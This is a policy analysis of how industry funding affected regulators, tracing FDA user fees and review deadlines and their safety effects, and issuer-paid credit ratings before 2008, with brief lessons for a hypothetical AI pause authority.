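Some of the changes serve the administration's economic policy. A company whose data included an early-stage US trial would pay half the usual application fee, saving $2.3 million at 2027 rates. Only US-based companies could receive the small-business waiver.

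*Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reports that the deal is also shorter and cheaper than its predecessors and involves less hiring, a first in thirty years. The FDA cites "high attrition" among its staff during PDUFA VII and promises regular updates on staffing, according to *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026). Renewals therefore don't always enlarge the programme, even though they have usually added to the FDA's duties.

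### How the terms grew beyond review times

The 1992 agreement was mostly about speed. The FDA agreed to act within six months on priority applications, which were for drugs that offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within 12 months on standard ones. FDA officials insisted that acting on an application could mean refusing it. Later agreements covered much more of the relationship between the agency and the companies.

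| Agreement | Examples of what the FDA agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Meet deadlines for reviews and clear the backlog |
| 1997 | Act on most standard applications within 10 months, answer appeals in disputes within 30 days, assess certain trial plans within 45 days, and hold more meetings with companies |
| 2002 | Warn companies early about faults in an application, and try out reviewing some applications in parts |
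| 2007 | Set timetables for discussing labels and follow-up studies |
| 2022 | Create new types of meeting, hire more than 200 staff, and make more use of real-world evidence |
| 2026 (proposed) | Give priority to questions about main trials, and hold meetings before and after factory inspections |

The 1997 terms extended to the years before a company applies for approval. For instance, the FDA could still halt a trial, but industry negotiated a 30-day deadline for the agency to respond when a company sent new data to get the trial restarted. An order to halt a trial, called a clinical hold, is the closest thing in drug regulation to an order to stop training an AI model.

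More recent agreements also cover what counts as good evidence. Real-world evidence comes from sources such as patients' medical records instead of conventional trials. The 2022 letter included a programme to improve the quality of this evidence, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article calling for structural reform of the FDA. Under PDUFA VIII, companies could discuss it in ordinary meetings with the agency. Another programme helps companies develop endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures, for rare diseases. It would accept up to four proposals in 2028 and six in 2029, and then become a regular type of meeting.

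These terms don't lower the legal standard for approving a drug. A rare disease may have too few patients for a large trial, so regulators and companies have good reason to discuss other kinds of evidence. However, the companies that must meet the standard help decide which methods the FDA will spend staff time on. In a similar agreement with a pause authority, AI developers might negotiate which tests count as evidence that a model is safe, even if they had no say in the authority's decisions about particular models.

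### When fees began to pay for safety monitoring

For the first ten years, user fees paid for the FDA's work on drugs before approval but not for monitoring them afterwards. The withdrawal of several well-known drugs made this gap harder to defend. Posicor, a blood pressure drug, was withdrawn in 1998 after less than a year on sale because of reports of dangerous interactions with other medicines. The FDA plainly needed more money for monitoring, whether or not faster reviews had made such failures more common.

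The 2002 renewal was the first to let the FDA use fees to monitor drugs for side effects after approval. The fees could pay for monitoring drugs submitted from October of that year, usually for two years after approval, or three if the drugs carried particular risks. Monitoring older drugs still depended on appropriations. The FDA planned to double its side-effect monitoring staff to almost 100.

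Congress went further in 2007 with a law that renewed the fees, provided more money for safety monitoring, and gave the FDA power to require new studies and label changes after a drug was on sale. The renewal was a chance to strengthen the regulator as well as to bargain over its performance. Fees now also support Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying the safety of drugs in use.

The early restriction affected the FDA's work outside drug review. According to Woodcock and Junod, by the end of the 2002 agreement the agency had moved resources away from research, inspections and training to meet its review deadlines. Companies had paid for a specific service, and the agency had to deliver it even when public funding for its other work fell short.

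### The FDA's answers to the five funding questions

The FDA collects fees from many companies and doesn't depend on any one of them. One full application fee equals about a third of one per cent of the $1.4 billion in fees its human drugs programme received in 2022. Washington Mutual, by comparison, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its supervisor's budget. But FDA officials insisted that the industry present a single position in negotiations. This makes the talks manageable, though it also lets hundreds of payers bargain as a group.

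A company can't take its fee to a more lenient US agency, and the FDA's income hardly depends on whether it approves a drug. In 1983 officials discussed charging only for approved drugs, which would have given the FDA a direct financial reason to approve them. Under the present rules, an approval brings in program fees of at most $2.1 million a year per application, and the actual incentive is smaller because the FDA adjusts its rates to reach a revenue target. In the earlier model of a decision to halt, B (the budget lost through an adverse decision) is close to zero for a single drug.

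The companies therefore have their main chance to influence the FDA when the fees are renewed, because they help decide the amount, the conditions and what the money may buy. In 2007 a group of former FDA commissioners, including David Kessler, who had led the agency when the fees began, said they would prefer an appropriation of the same size to PDUFA. The companies have lobbied for larger appropriations as well as for PDUFA, partly because critics said the FDA relied too much on their money.

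The companies also have a strong reason to keep the FDA running. They can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so a lapse in funding would delay their own products. This limits how hard they can bargain when the fees come up for renewal. A pause authority would have the same protection if developers needed its permission before training or releasing a model. If they could continue until it ordered them to stop, they might welcome a lapse in its funding.

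## Whether user fees changed the FDA's decisions

The claim that user fees changed the FDA can mean that fees made reviews faster, that the deadlines attached to them made some approvals less safe, or that industry money made the agency lenient. The evidence is strong for faster reviews and reasonable for some harm from deadlines, but hardly any studies test leniency directly. In public debate, people often use evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

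### Faster reviews

Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, measured the median time from application to approval in GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002):

| Type of application | 1993 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drugs | 27 months | 15 months | 14 months |
| Priority drugs | 21 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Biologics | 15 months | 12 months | 22 months |

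Most of the gain for drugs came in the first few years. The table groups applications by year of approval, so the 1993 figures include old cases from the backlog and probably exaggerate the improvement. Some of the gain didn't last. For standard drugs with a wholly new active ingredient, the median time fell to about 13 months in 1998 but was back at 20 months by 2000. Biologics came under the same law and show no steady trend, though the FDA approved so few each year that a handful of difficult cases could move the median.

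User fees may not be the only reason the FDA's reviews got faster. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of money for staff mattered much more than its source. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), federal money had already begun to pay for more staff about five years before the fees started.

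That headline is too strong, because fees allowed the FDA to increase its drug and biologic review staff from about 1,300 to about 2,300. If the extra staff made reviews faster, so did the fees. The study implies that Congress could have achieved similar speed if taxes had paid for the staff. Its estimate also can't hold for an increase this large, because 1,000 extra staff would then have cut 33 months from reviews that took 27 months.

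The economist Mary Olson, in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the increase in review speed at 50 per cent and doubted that a bigger budget could account for it. She also considered the new incentives that came with the fees and the influence of politicians. If incentives explain much of the increase, the same number of reviewers would have been slower without deadlines. Anyone designing an AI regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because extra staff and tight deadlines carry different risks.

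### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers issued a correction. A follow-up study covering a longer period now provides better evidence.

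In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak at six months. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the original deadline and moved to the tenth after the 1997 agreement shortened it, although the fall after the tenth month was less clear-cut. It is hard to explain this shift by anything other than the change in the deadline.

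The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the year, the novelty of the drug, its priority status and the company's experience. The drugs approved just before a deadline had:

- 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label;
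- 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons;
- about 70 per cent more safety alerts.

They were also somewhat more likely to have a dosage form discontinued, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

If companies withdrew 2 per cent of other drugs for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that they withdrew about 12 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline. But this ratio is very uncertain because withdrawals are so rare. The study's standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32, so the data support a higher withdrawal rate for these drugs but do not show how much higher it was.

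Late in a review, FDA reviewers settle the wording of the label, and the agency consults outside advisers about difficult drugs. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time for either. The 2012 study found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. It had weaker evidence that the drugs that missed this step were the ones approved just before the deadline.

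Carpenter and his co-authors note that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it kept missing its goals. The agency also faced other pressures. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that investors, financial analysts and patient groups begin to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that reputation is a very big incentive for agencies. A tax-funded FDA with public deadlines would have felt much of this pressure too.

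Drugs approved near the deadline may have more problems because difficult drugs take longer to review, even if nobody rushed. Reviewers might approve the clear cases early and argue over the doubtful ones until the last week. The researchers adjusted for measurable differences and repeated the analysis on matched groups of similar drugs, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out differences they didn't measure. The study also compares drugs approved under deadlines with one another, so it can't show that approvals as a whole became less safe after 1992. In 2008 the FDA began to relax its adherence to the review goals, which may have changed the effect.

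Evidence on whether drugs reviewed faster had more safety problems is mixed. In *The risk we bear* (2008), Olson examined drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and found that those reviewed faster had a greater number of serious adverse reactions, after adjusting for how widely patients used the drugs, how ill the patients were and how novel the drugs were. A later study led by Joseph Ross of Yale followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. According to BioSpace's *Faster FDA Approvals?*, 71 of them were later withdrawn, given a new black-box warning or made the subject of a public safety announcement. But KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reported that drugs approved in under 200 days were less likely to have such problems, perhaps because some companies had submitted clearer evidence of safety.

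The two studies cover different years and measure different harms, but in both, a short review is a poor measure of how hurried the reviewers were. Drugs with clean evidence are reviewed quickly, as are urgently needed drugs for serious diseases, which often carry more risk. The cluster of decisions just before deadlines is better evidence of haste, because the timing of a deadline is unrelated to how dangerous a drug is.

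### Warnings and withdrawals before and after 1992

If deadlines or fees had done serious damage, one might expect more unsafe drugs to have reached the market after 1992, but the rate of safety withdrawals rose only slightly. GAO found that companies had withdrawn 6 of the 193 new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 for safety reasons (3.10 per cent), and 9 of the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.47 per cent). One fewer withdrawal in the second period would have made the two rates almost identical.

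Shorter periods give a more dramatic picture, which critics of the fees have used:

| Years of approval | Share later withdrawn for safety reasons |
|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 5.34% |

The withdrawal rate jumps between the last two rows, but it was also above 4 per cent in the late 1980s, when drug companies paid no fees. FDA officials told GAO that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that the four-year figures depended on a few cases. GAO replied that both comparisons showed a rise. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of new drugs withdrawn had not changed. There were too few withdrawals for any of these figures to rule out a moderate increase in unsafe approvals.

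In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank and colleagues (2014) counted new black-box warnings together with withdrawals to get larger numbers. They found 26.7 such events per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law, compared with 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before it. The Hospitalist reported that the researchers could not establish that the law caused the increase.

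A writer for NCPA, a think tank, objected that warnings and withdrawals mean different things. A withdrawal may suggest that the FDA should never have approved the drug, while a warning lets patients keep using it with more care. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the result. More warnings could result from more dangerous drugs, better detection of side effects or a more cautious FDA, and the combined count doesn't distinguish between these causes.

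Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure because they depend on what else doctors can prescribe. Patients taking the diabetes drug Rezulin died of liver failure, but it stayed on sale until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The antibiotic Raxar left the market after relatively few reports of harm because there were plenty of alternatives. The fees may also have changed where problems were discovered, since the first patients to take a drug are the first to suffer its rare side effects. GAO cited a study that found the United States was the first market for 49 per cent of the new drugs it approved from 1996 to 1998.

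### Lives gained and lost

Even if faster approval let through some harmful drugs, it also gave patients earlier access to useful ones. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the harm against the benefit. Using data on drug sales and review times, they estimated that earlier approval was worth $7 billion to $11 billion in extra profit to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, or $14 billion to $31 billion in total. They converted this total into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

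They also estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years to unsafe drugs. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal since 1992 to the new law and assumed that no patient benefited from any of the withdrawn drugs. By these estimates, the law did far more good than harm.

The result depends heavily on how money is converted into life-years. The "life-years gained" are a sum of money, including company profits, divided by the value of a life-year, rather than a count of the extra years patients lived. The published range corresponds to a value of $100,000 per life-year. Counting only the gain to consumers lowers the range to 70,000–200,000 life-years. Keeping the profits but valuing a life-year at $300,000 lowers it to 47,000–103,000, and the lower end no longer exceeds the loss.

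The estimate of harm is even less reliable, as the painkiller Vioxx shows. Merck sold Vioxx from 1999 to 2004 and withdrew it after studies linked it to heart attacks. Philipson and his co-authors counted 1,349 deaths from the drug using reports of side effects sent to the FDA, but most side effects are never reported there. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues instead used the records of a large California health plan. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, 44 per cent of them fatal. That implies 38,720 to 61,600 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and his co-authors used, Vioxx alone would account for 627,000 to 998,000 lost life-years.

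Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. The 1992 law also can't be responsible for all of the deaths, because without it the FDA might well have approved Vioxx anyway, only later. If the faster review gave Vioxx one extra year on sale out of about five, and the deaths were spread evenly over those years, the law would account for a fifth of them.

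| Assumptions | Life-years gained | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 140,000–310,000 | up to 56,000 |
| Count consumers' gains only | 70,000–200,000 | up to 56,000 |
| Value a life-year at $300,000 | 47,000–103,000 | up to 56,000 |
| Use Graham's estimate and blame the law for every Vioxx death | 140,000–310,000 | 627,000–998,000 from Vioxx alone |
| Use Graham's estimate and blame the law for one year in five | 140,000–310,000 | 125,000–200,000 from Vioxx alone |

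Whether the estimated net effect is positive or negative therefore depends on a single drug and on a guess about what the FDA would have done without the fees. The calculation does not show that the fees were worth it, but it does show that slow reviews also lead to deaths, an important point that critics of fast approval tend to leave out.

### Whether industry money made the FDA lenient

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group and persistent critic of the fees, surveyed the FDA's medical officers in 1998, and some reported that standards for approval had fallen. Peter Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, says the reviewing doctors had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. This is the most direct evidence for leniency, since it comes from people who had read the applications. But there was no matching survey from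 before 1992, so it is unclear whether managers overruled reviewers more often once the fees began. Managers may also have good reasons to overrule a reviewer.

Defenders reply that the fees pay for a timely answer, whatever the answer is. At a 2002 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a supporter of the programme said it "was not created to ensure approvals". Some evidence supports this view. The FDA meets its deadline by sending a decision, which can be a letter listing faults that the company must correct. The share of successful standard applications approved in the first round of review fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2001. The FDA and the industry both acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its goals. An agency set on pleasing companies would be unlikely to send back more of their applications.

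Researchers have also examined whether the FDA favours its most powerful payers, since large drug companies get faster approvals than small ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It traced the advantage mainly to reviewers' familiarity with companies that apply often and to faster review of the first drugs for a disease. This is evidence against special treatment for big firms, but it reveals little about whether the FDA is lenient towards the industry as a whole, which negotiates the fees as a group.

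Olson's 2008 study comes closest to separating the effect of the fees from the effect of faster reviews. After she adjusted for review speed, drugs that came under the fee programme showed little additional association with adverse reactions, which suggests that any harm came mainly through faster reviews. But if companies used their position as payers to obtain faster reviews, adjusting for speed would remove part of the influence that critics worry about.

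It is probably impossible to test cleanly whether the industry's money itself changed the FDA's decisions, because Congress introduced the money, the extra staff and the deadlines in one law. The rest of drug regulation was changing too. AIDS activists had pressed for earlier access to treatments, and in 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early signs of benefit. Even Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, writing in Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), attributed the effect both to the industry's money and to the legal changes and shifts in attitude that came with it. Isolating the effect of the money would require an agency with the same deadlines, staff and rules but funded by taxes, which the United States has never had.

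Comparing the FDA with foreign regulators doesn't show whether fees changed its decisions. The European Medicines Agency and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration get a larger share of their income from industry than the FDA does, so they should be more lenient if dependence on fees is enough to make a regulator lenient. But European reviewers also work to deadlines, as the FDA's do, which makes the effect of fees hard to separate from the effect of time limits. Companies also often apply in the United States first, so other regulators can learn from American patients before they decide, which might improve their safety records. Differences in law or medical practice might also make those records worse than the FDA's. A useful comparison would have to follow the same drugs through several agencies that had the same evidence at the same time.

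Critics such as Public Citizen argue that if a conflict of interest is hard to detect and its victims are patients, the public shouldn't have to prove harm before removing it. Defenders answer that removing the fees without replacing the money would bring back the delays of the 1980s, which visibly harmed patients. The proposed 2027 renewal won't do much to settle the argument because it includes no measures of public health outcomes, which participants complained about at the FDA's April 2026 meeting.

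### What happened to the FDA's other work

The fees had a clearer effect on the work they did not fund. Between 1992 and 2000, the staff reviewing drugs and biologics grew by more than 1,000, while the staff for everything else, including food, medical devices and inspections, fell from 7,736 to 6,571. The share of the FDA's spending that went to this other work dropped from 83 to 71 per cent. By 2002 the agency had stopped routinely inspecting the makers of lower-risk medical devices.

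To keep its fees, the FDA had to spend a minimum amount on drug review each year. Officials could not know how much they had spent until the accounts closed at the end of the year, so they overspent to be safe. In seven of the first nine years they exceeded the minimum by between 3 and 10 per cent, and in 1996 by 23 per cent. The extra money came out of other programmes. In 2002 Congress allowed the agency to fall up to 5 per cent short without losing its fees.

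The trigger explains only part of the decline. From 1994 to 2001 the FDA also had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress ordered but did not fund. Managers could not easily take that money from drug review, so they cut programmes that had no user fees.

Even within drug review, the agreements shifted staff time towards working with companies. In 2001 the FDA received 1,471 meeting requests from industry. Reviewers estimated that a full meeting during clinical testing took 125 to 545 hours of staff time. Biologics reviewers spent about 12 days a year on training and professional development, although the agency recommended 20. The National Academies committee later concluded that the added staff had gone largely into shortening reviews and related work, such as dealing with industry, instead of strengthening all of the drug centre's functions.

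### What carries over to a pause authority

A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so drug companies pressed for speed, and the main danger was a hurried approval. AI development continues until someone stops it, so developers would lose nothing if a pause authority that could only order halts was slow. They would have reason to favour a small testing staff, long consultations and a high standard of proof. The authority would face pressure to do nothing, and it could fail the public by acting too late or not at all.

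Missing a deadline would also have a different effect at a pause authority, because training would continue, whereas a drug remains unapproved when the FDA misses its deadline. Suppose that testers find a dangerous capability and the board has 60 days to respond. If the case lapses on day 60, the developer gains by disputing every test until then. If training must stop on day 60 unless the board clears the model, the developer has a reason to hand over evidence quickly. The second rule would put the board under the pressure for speed that the FDA faces, but the developer would no longer gain by stalling.

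Once the authority had ordered a halt, its position would be much closer to the FDA's. The developer would be losing money every day and would press the authority to lift the order quickly. The FDA already faces this pressure when it halts a clinical trial. It had to respond to companies trying to restart trials 42 times in 1998 and 159 times in 2001. The findings on deadlines apply most directly here, because a fixed date for lifting a halt could lead reviewers to clear a model before they had finished examining the repair. The findings would apply from the start if developers needed permission before each large training run.

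The staffing result is useful under any of these designs. If reviews speed up mainly because an agency has more people, a regulator with the power to pause AI development can work quickly without taking money from developers, as long as the legislature funds enough testers. The FDA's experience also suggests protecting the inspection budget separately, because managers with a target for reviews will take staff from work that has no target.

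The approval of Vioxx may have done enough harm to outweigh years of gains from faster reviews, so a regulator can decide well nearly every time and still do more harm than good. With only a few frontier developers to oversee, a pause authority might make too few decisions for anyone to detect leniency from the results. Outsiders would have to judge it by how it made its decisions, including how often the board overruled its testers. A legislature could make this easier by introducing industry funding and decision deadlines a few years apart. Congress introduced both at once in 1992, and researchers are still trying to separate their effects.

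## What issuer-pays funding did to credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings offer better evidence than drug regulation of what happens when the payer also chooses the assessor, because a bond issuer that disliked a rating could hire another agency.

### What a rating is and why investors needed one

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how safe a debt is, on a scale from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower already in default. Bonds graded BBB- or higher are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". Each step on the scale, such as from A to A-, is called a notch.

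Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the third-largest agency, grade the chance of default. Moody's grades the expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of their money investors would lose in a default. For its top grade, Aaa, the expected loss over five years is below 0.0016 per cent, or $16 on a $1 million bond. These definitions come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis.

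John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909 and sold them to investors as a book. No law required anyone to use them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that the ratings still changed bond yields, so investors seem to have learned something from them.

Regulators later wrote ratings into law. From 1931, national banks could keep a publicly traded bond on their books at full value only if it was rated BBB or better. In 1951, insurance regulators began to require more capital against lower-rated bonds, and the SEC did the same for brokers in 1975. The SEC feared that brokers' demand for high ratings would produce lenient raters, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It did not check the ratings themselves. When Congress gave the SEC power to oversee the agencies in 2006, it barred the SEC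 from regulating the substance or methods of ratings.

These rules made a high rating valuable even to an investor who distrusted it. Under a 2001 rule, an American bank needed five times as much capital to hold a BBB mortgage security as an AAA one, and ten times as much to hold a BB one. Investors also had little recourse if a rating proved wrong. Courts treated ratings as opinions, and in 1999 a judge ruled that it was "not reasonable" for an investor to rely on them.

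### Why the agencies began to charge issuers

For about sixty years, investors paid for ratings through subscriptions. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed for corporate bonds in 1974.

Economists usually offer several explanations for why rating agencies began charging issuers. Photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating book that only one of them had bought. After the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, nervous investors wanted reassurance about other borrowers, which gave issuers a reason to pay for a rating. It is hard to say how much each explanation mattered. The SEC's 1975 rule can't have caused the change because it came later, but the older rules for banks and insurers already made ratings useful to issuers.

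Charging issuers let rating agencies publish their ratings for free. Subscriptions bring in less than a published rating is worth, because investors who pay nothing also benefit from it. Published safety tests of AI models would raise the same funding problem, since everyone would benefit from the results but few would volunteer to pay for them.

### How a mortgage security got its rating

The ratings that failed were mostly for bonds backed by home loans. An investment bank moved thousands of mortgages into a separate legal entity, which sold bonds and repaid them from the homeowners' monthly payments. The bonds came in layers called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche were paid first, and holders of the lowest took the first losses. In the Commission's typical example, AAA bonds made up 80 per cent of the total, A and AA bonds 15 per cent, and lower-rated bonds 5 per cent.

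To rate such a security, Moody's analysts first estimated the average loss on the pool from features such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the house's value. They then assumed a range of possible losses around that average, calculated how often and how badly losses would reach each tranche, and compared each tranche's expected loss with the benchmark for each grade. A committee voted on the rating and could depart from the model.

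Banks then repackaged the riskier tranches into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO might pool BBB tranches from many mortgage securities and issue new bonds against them, with about three-quarters of the new bonds rated AAA. Whether those ratings were justified depended on how likely the BBB tranches were to fail together.

Suppose a CDO holds two $1 bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing, and issues a senior bond and a junior bond of $1 each. The senior bond fails only if both underlying bonds fail. The chance of that is 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent) if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail together, in which case the senior bond is as risky as either underlying bond. The assumed correlation can therefore change the estimated risk tenfold, and a national fall in house prices makes mortgages fail together.

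The bank that arranged a CDO had a strong bargaining position with the rating agencies. Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the process in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* Banks had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely rating before they asked for one. The sale of the CDO usually depended on getting particular ratings. If the bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

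An agency earned up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage security and up to $750,000 for rating a CDO, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The investment bank earned $5 million to $10 million per CDO. Annual revenue at the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and the subcommittee attributed most of the increase to complex products.

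### What happened to the top-rated securities

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its Aaa grade to 42,625 tranches of mortgage securities, or 90 per cent by value of all those it rated. It gave 9,029 of these grades in 2006, more than 30 every working day, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. By 2010, only four American corporations had an Aaa grade.

The Commission tracked securities issued in 2006. Baa is Moody's equivalent of BBB, and the last column counts securities that had missed a principal payment by the time of the 2010 report.

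| Original Moody's rating | Downgraded | Missed a principal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa mortgage securities | about 80% | just under 10% |
| Baa mortgage securities | over 90% | over 80% |
| Aaa CDOs | over 90% | over 80% |
| Baa CDOs | over 90% | over 90% |

The Senate investigation's figure is harsher, with over 90 per cent of the AAA ratings on mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 downgraded to junk. These figures measure downgrades, though critics often quote them as losses. Most of the Aaa mortgage securities in the table were still making their payments, and a security that missed a payment did not necessarily lose much. Even so, the original grades were badly wrong. If a tenth of the securities lost 1 per cent of their principal, the average loss would be 0.1 per cent, about sixty times Moody's limit for an Aaa bond. The Aaa CDOs failed on a much larger scale because many were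 built from the Baa tranches that collapsed.

The agencies were also slow to react. An index based on the cost of insuring BBB mortgage securities had fallen by about a third by the end of February 2007, but Moody's did not downgrade large numbers of comparable securities until October. Moody's was still giving Aaa ratings to billions of dollars of new securities after the first mass downgrades that July.

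### How shopping inflates honest ratings

Ratings can be too high even if every agency gives its honest opinion. Ratings shopping means asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the most favourable. Suppose that two agencies rate the same bond, and that their errors are unbiased, independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch. About two ratings in three will then be within a notch of the truth. If the issuer publishes the higher rating, it will be too high by an average of

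1/√π = 0.56 notches.

With three agencies, the best rating is too high by 3/(2√π), or 0.85 notches, on average. This happens even when no agency does anything wrong, because the issuer discards the ratings with less favorable errors.

Shopping also makes it easier to pass a fixed threshold. If a bond deserves a grade one notch below investment grade, a single agency would rate it investment grade 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agency does so is 29 per cent with two agencies and 40 per cent with three.

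The effect depends on how much the agencies disagree. If the standard deviation of their errors is two notches instead of one, the inflation doubles. If the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, the issuer gains less from shopping. With a correlation of 0.75 between two agencies' errors, the better rating is only 0.28 notches too high.

In 2009, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of ratings shopping, in which issuers seek ratings from several agencies and publish the most favorable. In their model, agencies largely agree about simple bonds, so issuers gain little by shopping. Agencies disagree more about complex bonds, so the published ratings become inflated even though each agency's own estimates are unbiased. More competition among agencies makes the inflation worse because issuers have more ratings to choose from.

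Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked. They would subtract 0.85 notches from the best of three ratings, for example. But issuers did not have to reveal the opinions they had rejected, and capital rules used the published grade without correction.

### When raters shade their opinions

A 2012 paper by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, an agency can overstate a bond's quality to win the fee but risks its reputation if the bond fails. Overstating quality is most profitable in a boom, when few bonds fail, and when many investors accept ratings without question.

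If agencies rated honestly, forcing issuers to publish every rating would largely stop them from benefiting by shopping for the highest one. It would help much less if the agencies had already raised their ratings to win the business.

Evidence on CDOs suggests that shopping was only part of the problem. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. If shopping were the only problem, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because two agencies had approved them. The paper also found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor had used more lenient assumptions. In the market for mortgage securities, Moody's and S&P each rated over 90 per cent of new issues by 2007, so at least 80 per cent must have carried ratings from both. Banks therefore had little opportunity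 to hide one agency's rating, although they could still use the competition between the two to seek better ratings before a sale.

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The agency had increased the share in 84 per cent of cases, and on average the AAA tranches were 12.1 per cent larger than the model implied. The changes were largest for the CDOs that looked worst. In the bottom fifth, 42.6 per cent of the CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 69.4 per cent AAA.

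Neither manager experience nor extra insurance, which could justify an adjustment if the model missed them, explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments did worse afterwards, a result Griffin and Tang also report in the version published in 2012. The 2009 version estimates that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its own model and default standards.

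This is strong evidence that the agency's discretion made ratings less accurate, but it doesn't show why the agency used it that way. Issuers paid for all of these ratings, so there is no comparison with CDO ratings that investors paid for. Senate investigators found more direct evidence about motive in internal emails that discussed delaying tougher criteria to "preserve market share". But S&P's president told Congress that the SEC's examination had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang note that the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails among more than two million.

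### What changed when issuers began to pay

The switch to issuer-pays in the 1970s provides a cleaner test. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in July 1974.

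Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's, so a recession or new regulation that affected both agencies equally can't explain the result.

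However, the higher ratings may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that once agencies charged issuers, they predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that investors paid. It suggests that issuers share more private information with agencies they pay. If so, S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 and corrected itself once it had better information. That would not easily explain why ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, unless private information also helped most with those bonds. Both studies could be right if payment gave agencies both better information and a reason to be generous.

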